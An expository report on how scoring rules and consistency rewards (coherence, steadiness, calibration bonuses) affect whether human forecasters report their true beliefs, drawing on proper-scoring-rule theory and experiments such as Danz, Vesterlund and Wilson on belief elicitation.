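# Rewarding Forecasters for Consistency When They Can Game the Reward

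## The forecaster, the principal and the kinds of consistency

People who ask for forecasts want them to be accurate, and many also want them to be consistent. They want a forecaster whose numbers do not contradict one another, who does not change his mind every week, and whose 70% forecasts come true about seven times in ten. Some choose what to pay for or whom to hire according to these preferences. A forecaster who knows how the reward works can choose his numbers to suit it, and economists, statisticians and psychologists have studied the effects of such rewards.

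*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) starts with a governor or senator who is thinking of running for president at the next election and wants to hire a professional forecaster to estimate her chances. She has watched one forecaster publish predictions throughout the campaign that just ended, but she has only one result to check them against. If he gave the eventual winner 60%, he may have known a great deal or he may have been guessing. So she will be tempted to look for signs of skill in the series of predictions itself.

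Other employers face the same temptation, because outcomes arrive slowly. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a tournament in forecasting world politics, covered almost 500 questions in four years. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which uses the project's data, points out that a newly hired analyst has no record and that some questions, such as those on climate change, will resolve only in the distant future. An earlier sign of skill would be useful. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* claims to have found one for AI forecasting agents, whose consistency it says tracks their accuracy.

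The politician is the **principal**, the person or body that asks for forecasts and sets the payment, the test or the hiring rule. The forecaster's **belief** is the probability he holds, and his **report** is the probability he states. A **strategic forecaster** reports whatever maximises his expected reward, whether or not he believes it, so he reports honestly if that earns the most. A payment, test or contest is **incentive-compatible** if honest reporting is an optimal strategy. A **consistency reward** is any part of the reward that depends on how the forecaster's reports fit together, or fit observed frequencies, rather than on the accuracy of each one.

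It is hard to say how many real forecasters are strategic. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) found evidence suggesting that strategic incentives bias surveys of professional forecasters. Deb and colleagues, however, cite a report from industry experts that forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. They take this as a hint that forecasters tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. That reading seems generous, because a forecaster who skewed his published forecast and then copied it into the anonymous survey would produce the same pattern.

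### What the forecaster wants

The forecaster may simply want money, with pay that rises with his score. Higher is better on some measures of performance, but others, usually called losses, add up error, so lower is better. The best-known example is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 60% forecast has a loss of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. A forecaster whose pay falls as his loss rises cares about his average loss. Under what theorists call proper scoring rules, which include the Brier loss, he can do no better than report what he believes.

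The politician instead offers a job, and the forecaster gains as much by narrowly meeting the standard for it as by easily exceeding it. The same is true of any pass-or-fail test. He therefore cares only about his chance of passing, and if his record so far falls short, he has reason to report whatever might still let him pass instead of what he thinks. Ordinary clients may set such a test without meaning to. The psychologist J. Frank Yates found that people who receive probability forecasts put weight on whether a forecast was "correct" in a yes-or-no sense and pay special attention to how extreme it was. A forecaster who said 90% and was right would probably impress such clients more than one who said 60%, even if 60% was the better estimate.

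A forecaster may instead want to come first. Suppose three forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and two of them say so. If the third also says 60%, all three tie. If he says 90%, his Brier loss is 0.01 against their 0.16 when the event happens, and 0.81 against their 0.36 when it doesn't. His expected loss worsens from 0.24 to 0.33, but he now wins outright 60% of the time. The model in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* similarly implies that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one.

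According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), most real-world forecasting settings are contests that rank the forecasters and give prizes only to those at the top. One reason is publicity, since the Netflix Prize would hardly have drawn as much attention without a million dollars for the winner. The paper also quotes a contestant who described combining several models and then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, rather than the one he thought most accurate.

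### Coherence, steadiness and calibration

**Coherence** means that forecasts on related questions obey the laws of probability. Suppose the election forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. Only one of them can win, so the true chances cannot add up to more than 100%, and at least one of his numbers must be too high. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives another example, in which one event gets 95% and a second event, which must happen whenever the first does, gets only 55%. This is like rating a landslide more likely than a win. Coherence appeals to a principal because she can catch such errors on the day of the forecast, without knowing anything about the election.

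The evidence that coherent people are also more accurate is mixed. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) review earlier research in *How generalizable is good judgment?* and find that most studies show only a weak connection between the two. But they also cite studies in which researchers gave people several coherence tasks and weighted their forecasts by the results. The weighted group forecast was in some cases more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. In their own surveys, the "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, did at least as well on coherence tasks as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates.

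**Steadiness** means small or few changes between successive forecasts of the same event. A forecaster who gives a candidate 70% one week and 40% the next is unsteady. He has not contradicted himself, since news in between may have justified the drop. But one would expect a well-informed forecaster to need such drops less often, because he has less left to learn.

The data of Atanasov and colleagues support this. They followed 515 volunteers over 481 questions and measured the average size of each person's revisions. The typical revision was 20 percentage points. On a version of the Brier loss that runs from 0 to 2, their model estimated a loss of 0.36 for an untrained forecaster with average habits, 0.33 for one who moved in steps of 10 points, and 0.39 for one who moved in steps of 31 points. The volunteers received gift certificates for attempting enough questions, and a leaderboard ranked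 them on accuracy. Nobody paid them to take small steps, so the steadiness was presumably natural.

Two of their other findings suggest that small revisions are a sign of skill rather than a cause of it. The volunteers who made small revisions had mostly made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. And when the researchers recomputed the forecasts with the revisions enlarged by 20 to 30%, accuracy improved by only about 0.3%, so there is no reason to think that the volunteers would have gained by moving less. Volunteers who often re-entered their old number unchanged were a little less accurate than the rest.

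**Calibration** compares forecasts with outcomes. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives probability *p* should occur in about a share *p* of cases. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of twenty days, good calibration means that it rains on about fourteen of them. If it rains on only ten, his "70%" was really a 50%. A principal can take a calibrated forecaster's probabilities at face value, which is most of what she wants from them. Mellers and colleagues name meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as examples of good calibration, and all of them get regular, clear feedback on their judgments. The politician with her one election cannot check calibration, because that takes many outcomes.

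### What happens when consistency pays

All of this evidence comes from people who were not rewarded for consistency. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, ran an experiment in which they could add such a reward. Students looked at a text of 1,966 letters for one minute and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared. They then did the same with a second text, knowing that it contained the same number of e's. The correct answer was 233, and every student earned more for being closer to it.

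In the control group that was the whole task. The two estimates differed by 53.8 on average, and students with larger gaps also made larger errors (the correlation was 0.43), so a small gap was a fair sign of ability. In the other group, each estimator knew that a principal would see his gap and one rival's, then pick one of them for a third task. The estimator who was picked received ten euros plus a further payment for accuracy. Three quarters of the principals picked the estimator with the smaller gap. But the average gap in this group was only 17.3, and gap size no longer had any detectable relation to accuracy. A relation may still exist, because the group had 64 estimators and a correlation is harder to find when nearly everyone's gap is small. The fall in the gap itself is large and not in doubt. The journal version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017),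 also argues that consistency goes with skill, so others value it and people therefore act consistently.

An estimator in that second group could cheat the principal in two ways. If his second look at the text gave him a better number than his first, he had a reason to suppress it and repeat the first number. This is the **informed forecaster who misreports**, and the principal loses knowledge that the forecaster has. If he had no idea how many e's there were, he could write down any number twice. He is then the **ignorant forecaster who passes for informed**, and the principal hires or pays the wrong person.

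Consistency rewards are not the only cause of misreporting. Predd and colleagues show that a forecaster also has reason to misreport when the loss is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. A forecaster who believes 60% and says so expects a loss of 0.48. If he says 65%, he expects 0.47. His expected loss keeps falling as he goes higher, reaching 0.40 at 100%, so a principal who uses this formula will get reports of certainty from a forecaster who is uncertain.

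A forecaster can be coherent, steady and calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. If he gives both candidates 50% in every two-way race, every week until polling day, he is coherent because his probabilities for each race add up to 100%, and perfectly steady because they never change. He is also perfectly calibrated, because exactly one candidate in each race wins, so exactly half of the events to which he gave 50% happen.

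An ignorant forecaster can even beat an informed one on plain accuracy if the principal chooses the wrong measure. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters who each gave a single number for the next day. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean. The "pessimist" said 0.05 every day, and the "optimist" said 5. The statistician won easily on squared error. The pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and beat her by a factor of about eighteen on absolute percentage error. The optimist came first on relative error, which divides by the forecast instead of the outcome. None of them was gaming the measures. The statistician lost on absolute error because it favours the median, which is far from the mean when values are this lopsided.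 If she had known the measure and reported the median, her absolute error would have been 0.86, the lowest of all.

### A warning about the word

Gneiting's remedy is to tell the forecaster beforehand either which scoring function will apply or which feature of his probability distribution to report, and in the second case to use a scoring function that is "consistent" for that feature. The term goes back to a 1985 paper by Murphy and Daan. A scoring function is consistent for the mean if a forecaster minimises his expected loss by reporting his mean, as he does under squared error. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) first requires a scoring function to be incentive-compatible, then defines consistency in that sense. So in statistics, a **consistent scoring function** is one that makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. The term does not mean that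 the function rewards him for coherence or steadiness across his reports.

Psychologists such as Mellers and colleagues use the word differently, calling a judge consistent if he treats like cases alike. In one study they describe, 27 general practitioners read 45 patient histories, five of which appeared twice, and estimated the probability of heart failure in each. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two answers were more than 20 points apart.

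Finally, in weather forecasting, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) uses "consistency" to mean the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast he issues, or in other words, honesty. By that definition, the man who gave both candidates 60% is fully consistent if he believed both numbers.

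## Which scoring rules make honest reports optimal

A principal who wants to reward consistency as well as accuracy has to start with a payment for accuracy that does not itself reward misreporting. A penalty equal to the absolute distance between report and outcome does reward it, as the example from Predd and colleagues showed. A forecaster who believes that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and who reports *r*, expects to lose 0.7 − 0.4*r*, so he reports 100%. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, the economist P.J. Healy shows that under this rule everyone whose belief is above 50% will report 100% and everyone whose belief is below 50% will report 0%, so the principal learns only which result each forecaster thinks is more likely.

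If a forecaster believes an election outcome has a 70% chance and reports a probability r, his expected Brier loss is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which equals 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the election, and his report can't change it. The other term is zero if he reports 70% and positive otherwise. Reporting 80% raises his expected loss to 0.22, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

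The Brier loss is therefore **strictly proper**, meaning that every report other than the honest one does worse. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), in 1950 Brier became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1956, John McCarthy became the first to state the property clearly.

The difference between proper and strictly proper scoring rules matters in practice. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a "zero-one" score that gives the forecaster a point if the outcome he rated most likely happens. If he believes 70%, he has a 70% chance of the point whether he says 51%, 70% or 99%, so the score gives him no reason either to lie or to be honest. If his clients are impressed by extreme forecasts, as Yates's research suggests they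 will be, he does best to say 99%.

### The tangent-line argument

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all have the same structure, which Healy explains with a menu of bets. Suppose the forecaster can choose between a bet that pays $100 if the candidate wins and one that pays $100 if she loses. If he believes she has a 60% chance of winning, the first bet is worth $60 to him and the second $40, so his choice reveals that his belief is above 50%. Now add a third option, $75 for certain. He will take it if his belief is between 25% and 75%, so his choice now places his belief in one of three ranges. Adding more bets can narrow the ranges. A scoring rule is the limit of this process, with one bet for every possible report.

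From here on, S(r, y) is the score a forecaster gets if he reports r and the outcome is y, coded 1 or 0 as before. Higher scores are better, so the Brier score is minus the Brier loss.

Picture a graph with the forecaster's belief along the bottom and his expected score up the side. Each report is a straight line on this graph. It starts at S(r, 0) on the left, where he is sure the event will not happen, and ends at S(r, 1) on the right, where he is sure it will. At any given belief, he picks the report whose line is highest. The tops of all the lines together trace out a curve, G, and this curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, because the highest of a set of straight lines always does. Honesty is optimal if the line for each report r touches the curve at belief r and never rises above it, or in other words if it is a tangent. So a score is proper exactly when it has the form

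S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r)

for some convex function G, where G′(r) is the slope of G at r.

Any scoring rule of this form is proper. A forecaster who believes p expects y to be p on average, so if he reports r, his expected score is G(r) + G′(r)(p − r). This is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so his expected score is at most G(p), which he achieves by reporting p. If G has no straight stretches, every other report gives him a lower expected score, so the rule is strictly proper. Where G has a corner, G′(r) can be the slope of any line that touches the curve there and never rises above it.

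For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). Its graph is a shallow bowl that falls from 0 at a belief of 0% to −0.25 at 50% and rises back to 0 at 100%. At 70% its height is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4. The tangent at that point reaches −0.09 at the right-hand edge of the graph, which is the forecaster's score if he says 70% and the candidate wins, and −0.49 at the left-hand edge, which is his score if she loses.

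The **logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its curve, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is also bowl-shaped, but it becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1. A forecaster who says 0% and sees the event happen scores minus infinity. For the zero-one score, G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is V-shaped. All reports above 50% lie on the right arm of the V, so the forecaster in the earlier example could say 51% or 99% and get the same score.

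McCarthy stated the result for events with finitely many outcomes. In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage gave a version that he called "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery proved the result rigorously and extended it to forecasts of any quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, where the forecaster reports a whole distribution instead of a single probability.

### What a lie costs

A forecaster who believes p and reports r gets the height of the wrong tangent instead of the height of the curve. His expected cost is the gap between them:

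G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

Mathematicians call this gap the **Bregman divergence**. For the Brier score it simplifies to (p − r)², so someone who believes 70% and says 90% loses 0.04 in expectation, as does someone who believes 90% and says 70%. (These losses double on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, which Atanasov and colleagues used.) The logarithmic score is not symmetric. Someone who believes 70% and says 90% loses 0.154 in expectation, someone who believes 90% and says 70% loses 0.116, and someone who says 100% with any doubt has an infinite expected loss. Among scoring rules that make honest reports optimal, only the Brier score and its rescalings are symmetric for a yes-or-no event. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with the proof that a symmetric expected loss has to depend on the squared difference between belief and report.

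Under the Brier score, a lie worsens a forecaster's expected score by the square of its size. A lie of ten percentage points worsens it by 0.01, and a lie of one point by 0.0001. A forecaster therefore needs only a weak motive to shade his report by a point or two.

### Bets at every price

The statistician Mark Schervish found another way to describe proper scores in 1989. In his description, the principal offers many small bets on the event, one at every price between 0 and 1. A bet at price q costs q and pays 1 if the event happens. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 70% chance wants every bet priced below 0.70 and none priced above it. The principal asks him for a report r and enters him into all the bets priced below r, so he gets exactly the bets he wants if he reports honestly.

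Gneiting and Raftery restate Schervish's theorem that, under mild continuity conditions, every proper score is equivalent to a bundle of such bets. The scores differ only in the weight they put on each price, which is the second derivative of G at that price. The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a price of 0.5 and about 101 at a price of 0.01, so it penalizes errors about rare events far more heavily. The zero-one score puts all its weight on the bet at 0.5. A score is strictly proper only if it puts some weight in every interval of prices, however narrow, since otherwise the forecaster could move his report across the empty interval without changing his score.

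The bets also show why lying lowers the forecaster's expected score. If he believes 70% and says 90%, he also buys the bets priced between 0.70 and 0.90, each of which he thinks is worth 0.70. He overpays by 0.10 on average. With a weight of 2 over a range of 0.20, his expected loss is 2 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.04, the same as before.

Each price also corresponds to a decision. A politician who will run only if her chance of winning is above 40% needs to know whether it is, and cares much less whether it is 70% or 80%. She could use a score that puts most of its weight near 0.4. But Healy's slides show that if the payment has to stay between 0 and 1, the weights cannot add up to more than 2, so extra weight at 0.4 means weaker incentives elsewhere. The Brier score spreads the weight evenly, which makes its weakest incentive as strong as this limit allows. A principal may also choose a proper score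 for how much effort it draws from the forecaster, but that is a separate problem.

The tangent-line argument also applies outside scoring, whenever the expected reward for each report is a straight line in what the person privately knows. Take a bidder who values a painting at v. Each bid gives him some chance x of winning and some expected payment t, so he expects to gain vx − t, which is a straight line in v with slope x. Bidding his true value is optimal if these lines are the tangents of a convex function, which requires that a higher bid never lower the chance of winning. Frongillo and Kash have developed the general theorem, which includes scoring rules and auctions as special cases. The argument also applies to hiring. If a forecaster cares only about getting the job, his expected reward is his chance of getting it, which for any given report is a straight line in his belief.

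### Adding a bonus

Waghmare and Ziegel note that a proper score stays proper if the principal multiplies it by a positive constant or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome. For example, if she pays the forecaster an extra $100 whenever the candidate wins, his report doesn't affect whether he gets the bonus, so his best report stays the same.

Other seemingly harmless changes to a scoring rule can reward dishonest reports. Weather forecasters often use a "skill score", which divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average, by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The problem is worst with a single event. Suppose the reference forecast is 20%. Its Brier loss is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not,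 so dividing by it makes the forecaster's errors count sixteen times as much when the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% then maximizes their expected score by reporting about 13%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, this distortion fades as the principal averages over many independent forecasts.

Suppose the principal adds to the Brier score a bonus c(r) that depends on the report but not on the outcome. Many consistency rewards have this form, since part of their appeal is that she can pay them before the outcome is known. For example, she might pay for a forecast that is close to last week's, or for one that is far from 50%. The following derivation is this report's own and uses only the expected score that a forecaster loses by misreporting.

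A forecaster who believes p and reports q loses (q − p)² in expected score and gains c(q) − c(p) in bonus. He stays honest only if the gain is no larger than the loss. A forecaster who believes q must likewise have no reason to report p, so c(p) − c(q) cannot exceed (q − p)² either. Honesty at both beliefs therefore requires

|c(q) − c(p)| ≤ (q − p)²

This condition means the bonus cannot change at all with the forecaster's belief, because it has to hold for every pair of beliefs. Applied only to 50% and 70%, it would let the bonus differ by as much as 0.04. But it also applies to the beliefs in between. If we divide the range into ten steps of two points each, the bonus can change by at most 0.0004 over each step, and so by at most 0.004 in total. With a thousand steps, the limit is 0.00004. In general, n steps from p to q allow a total change of at most (q − p)²/n, which gets as close to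 zero as we like as n increases.

The tangent lines show that this holds for every proper score, with one exception. The slope of the line for report r is S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), the difference between what the forecaster gets if the event happens and what he gets if it does not. A bonus that ignores the outcome raises both ends of the line equally, so the slope stays the same. The slopes determine a convex curve up to its overall height, so the new lines can be tangents of a convex curve only if they have all moved up by the same amount. The exception is the logarithmic score, under which the principal can safely pay extra for reports of exactly 0% or 100%, because nobody with any doubt would risk an infinite loss.

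The slope of a bonus determines how far it moves the report. If the bonus is c(r) = 0.1r, the forecaster reports five percentage points above his belief, whatever that belief is. This lowers his expected accuracy score by 0.0025 but raises his bonus by 0.005.

A bonus for decisiveness can do more damage. Suppose the principal penalises reports near 50% by adding k·r(1 − r) to the Brier loss. With k = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 70% reports 75%. With k = 0.5 he reports 90%, and from k = 0.6 upwards he reports 100%. At k = 1 the formula becomes the absolute-error rule from the start of this section, since |r − y| = (r − y)² + r(1 − r) whenever y is 0 or 1. One way to explain why absolute error fails is that it adds this penalty to the Brier loss.

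Statisticians have made the same mistake with forecasts of quantities. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the "predictive model choice criterion", a loss that adds the variance of the forecast distribution to the squared error of its mean. The variance term is meant to favour sharper forecasts, but a forecaster who wants to minimise this loss will claim to be certain of a single value, however uncertain he is.

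The principal cannot avoid the problem by accepting only round numbers. If she allows only multiples of ten, a forecaster paid by the Brier score picks the one nearest to his belief, which Healy calls the midpoint property. Someone who believes 65% is then indifferent between 60% and 70%, so any difference in bonus decides which he reports. A bonus of 0.01 for saying 70% instead of 60% would make everyone who believes more than 60% prefer 70% to 60%.

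The one exception is for reports that no honest forecaster would make, since these don't have to be optimal for anybody. If the principal knows which reports these are, she can pay less for them without tempting anyone to lie. She can safely pay more for them only if the extra is less than the expected reward a forecaster would lose by lying from the nearest honest report. An outcome-independent bonus is harmless if it is constant over all the reports an honest forecaster might make and no other report earns more. A penalty for incoherence can pass this test, since an honest forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability never pays it. A bonus for steadiness or decisiveness fails if the forecaster's honest belief could be anywhere in a range over which the bonus varies.

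### Risk aversion and lottery payments

All these results assume that the forecaster values money linearly, so that a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to him. Most people would prefer the certain $50. In Healy's menu, a forecaster who values money linearly takes the certain $75 if his belief is between 25% and 75%. If his satisfaction instead grows with the square root of his payment, he takes it at any belief between about 13% and 87%, and the principal learns much less from his choice. If the same forecaster receives a dollar minus his Brier loss, he reports about 65% when he believes 70%, because moving his report towards 50% makes his income less variable.

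The results also assume that the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. A stake does no harm if he values money linearly and cannot influence the event, since it is then another amount that depends only on the outcome. It does matter if his forecast could change the result, for example by discouraging the candidate's donors, or if he is risk-averse. A risk-averse campaign employee who will lose his job if the candidate loses needs money most in that case, so he has reason to understate her chances, which would pay him more if she lost.

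According to Healy, Savage suggested two remedies for risk aversion in 1971, which were to keep the payments small or to pay in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Hossain and Okui (2013) developed the second into what economists call the **binarized scoring rule**. In one common version, the forecaster gets a chance of 1 − (r − y)² of winning a fixed prize, such as $8. Since he ends up with either $8 or nothing, he wants the highest overall chance of winning even if he is risk-averse, and an honest report gives him that. The lottery does not solve the problem of the campaign employee, who still values the $8 more if his candidate loses.

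The rule does require the forecaster to combine his probability for the event with his chances of winning the prize. If he believes 80% and says so, he has a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not. He has to treat this as an 84% chance overall (0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36%) and care only about that total. Healy describes the experimental evidence that people reason this way as "pretty negative" in general. In early tests, however, the binarized rule outperformed direct money payments, and it soon became the preferred method among experimental economists.

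### What people do when they see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the rule works as intended. In most studies, it is hard to tell whether participants report their beliefs truthfully, because nobody else knows what they believe. Danz and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants, who were undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, the right answer. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the screen showed the chance that it was red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Participants then reported how likely they thought it was that the urn was red. Repeating the number on the screen gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize, and any other number counted as a false report.

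Each group had about 60 participants, and the instructions told all of them that an accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chance of winning under each outcome as they moved a slider. Another saw no figures. A third had the figures and a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report. A fourth got a short verbal account of how the prize draw worked, without figures.

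| What participants saw | False reports, all rounds | When the stated chance was 50% | When it was not 50% | Moved towards 50% (when the stated chance was not 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full figures | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Figures and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Verbal account only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

People who saw the incentives misreported almost twice as often as people who did not. When the right answer was not 50%, those who saw the incentives misreported more than half the time, and those misreports were off by around 17 points on average. Only 15% of them were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those who did not see the incentives. The second group's errors probably came from confusion or carelessness, since they did not tend towards the middle.

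The figures may explain why. If someone knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70%, his chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This looks like a good trade, and it lowers his overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth eight cents on an $8 prize. Some participants said afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50% because this gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. They were not strategic forecasters by the definition used here, because they gave up expected reward. But they behaved as if they had added a small private bonus for caution to the official payment, and this was enough to move their reports a long way because small misreports reduce the expected reward so little.

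The calculator removed the pull towards 50%, but much misreporting remained. Danz and colleagues compared the groups and attribute about 38% of the false reports in the full-figures group to the task itself, 25% to failure to combine the probabilities, and 37% to some other feature of the incentives. These shares are rough because the effect of the calculator is only marginally significant. Ordinary risk aversion does not seem to explain the misreporting, since participants' choices between gambles and certain payments did not predict who misreported.

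The effect was smaller but persisted when participants had to work out an estimate rather than repeat a number from a screen. In the later part of each round, they saw balls drawn from the urn and had to revise their estimates. When the correct answer was neither close to 50% nor close to certainty, participants who saw the figures reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, against 2.9% for those who did not.

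In a second experiment, Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which people estimate how likely they are to win a contest at adding numbers. Among participants who did not see the incentives, men's estimates of their own chances were 15 points higher than women's, after allowing for performance. Among those who did, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each group had only about 70 people, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but a researcher with only the second set of reports would have concluded that the men were no more confident than the women.

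Direct payments have the same problem as lottery payments. When Danz and colleagues paid people directly by a Brier-type score, showing them the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% where the stated chance was not 50%. Healy recommends a different method, which turns Schervish's bets into a list. On each of 100 rows, the participant chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a stated probability, from 1% to 100%. One row, drawn at random, counts. In theory this is a clear improvement, because a lie just means getting the less attractive option on some rows, so nobody has to combine probabilities. However, Sun (2022) reports in unpublished conference slides, *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, that false reports also rose when participants saw the incentives of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, the family to which the list belongs. Danz, Vesterlund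 and Wilson (2024) conclude in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a review of such experiments, that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports in practice.

These were students playing for small prizes, and professionals paid by a proper score for years may learn that hedging costs them money. A principal could also withhold the figures and assure the forecaster that honesty pays, since this produced the most accurate reports in the experiment, but it is unlikely to work for long. Danz and colleagues ran another group that started without the figures but saw, after each round, what chance of winning their reports had earned them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

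## Penalising contradictions between related forecasts

A principal who scores every forecast with a strictly proper rule already punishes contradictions, even if she never checks for them. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and also a 60% chance of not winning. Exactly one of these will happen, so his total Brier loss is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the result. If he had said 50% to both, his loss would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and he could have done that without knowing anything more about the election.

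The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1974 that every contradiction leads to a loss of this kind. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) sets out his two definitions of coherence. In the first, the forecaster must buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the probability he gave it. He is coherent if no combination of trades loses him money in every outcome. The man with the two 60% forecasts is incoherent, because he would pay 1.20 for a pair of tickets that together pay out exactly 1. The second definition uses the Brier loss, and calls forecasts coherent if no rival set of forecasts has a lower total loss in every outcome. De Finetti proved that, under both definitions, the coherent forecasts are those that obey the laws of probability.

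In 1981 he added that only the scoring version gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. If someone else decides whether a forecaster buys or sells, a forecaster who expects to sell will name a higher price than he believes is fair.

### The nearest coherent forecast

The proof is easiest to see on a graph, with the forecast of a win on the horizontal axis and the forecast of a defeat on the vertical axis. The truth is the point (1, 0) if the candidate wins and (0, 1) if she loses. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the truth. Coherent forecasts add up to 1, so they form the straight line between the two truths. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The path between them meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance to either truth is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 greater from (0.6,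 0.6) than from (0.5, 0.5).

More questions add more dimensions, but the coherent forecasts are still the weighted averages of the possible truths. Predd and colleagues extended the argument to every continuous strictly proper rule by replacing the squared distance with the Bregman divergence, which is the extra loss a forecaster expects from reporting something other than their belief. They proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total loss in every outcome, and that no forecast has a lower total loss than a coherent one in every outcome. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, restate the theorem with a lower bound on the improvement. Switching to the nearest coherent forecast reduces the loss by at least the divergence between the two forecasts, whatever the outcome.

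The improvement can be larger than this minimum. For the forecaster who gives a landslide 95% and a win of any size 55%, the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance gives both events 75%.

| Result | Loss with 95% and 55% | Loss with 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Narrow win | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Defeat | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.08. The coherent forecast's penalty is lower by exactly that amount after a landslide or a defeat, and by 0.48 after a narrow win.

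The theorem shows that an incoherent forecast does worse than particular coherent ones near it, not that coherent forecasters do better in general. Someone who gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing would have done better with 85% and 15%, whatever the result. But if the candidate wins, that forecaster's loss is 0.05, a tenth of the loss for a coherent forecaster who gives both outcomes 50%.

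Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds when the score jumps as the report changes. Pruss (2021) shows in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that it can fail. His example is a strictly proper score for a two-way race, where higher is better and the score jumps at 50%. A coherent forecaster earns at least 1.71 if the candidate he favours wins and at most 0.71 if she loses. If the rule gave some incoherent report 1.2 in both cases, no coherent report would beat it in both. A forecaster with coherent beliefs would still prefer honesty, because even at 50% he expects about 1.21. Pruss proves that the theorem holds for finite scores exactly when they leave no such gaps. The Brier and logarithmic scores are continuous, so the exception matters little in practice.

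### Adding a penalty

The Brier loss already penalises contradictions, but only weakly. If a forecaster reports *p* for an event and *q* for its negation, a contradiction adds (p + q − 1)²/2 to the loss whatever the outcome. That is 0.02 for a contradiction of 20 percentage points and 0.0002 for one of two points. A principal who wants a stronger penalty, or one she can apply before the results are in, might add w(p + q − 1)² to the loss, where *w* is a weight she chooses.

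Unlike most payments that ignore the outcome, this one doesn't distort honest reports, provided that the forecaster's beliefs are coherent. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be his beliefs, let r₁, r₂ and so on be his reports, and let K(r) be any penalty that is zero when the reports are coherent and positive when they are not. His expected loss is

constant + (r₁ − b₁)² + (r₂ − b₂)² + … + w·K(r)

The squared terms are smallest when he reports his beliefs. So is the penalty, because his beliefs are coherent, which makes K zero, and K is never negative. Honesty is therefore his only best strategy, however large *w* is. The same proof works for any other strictly proper score, with that score's divergence in place of the squared terms.

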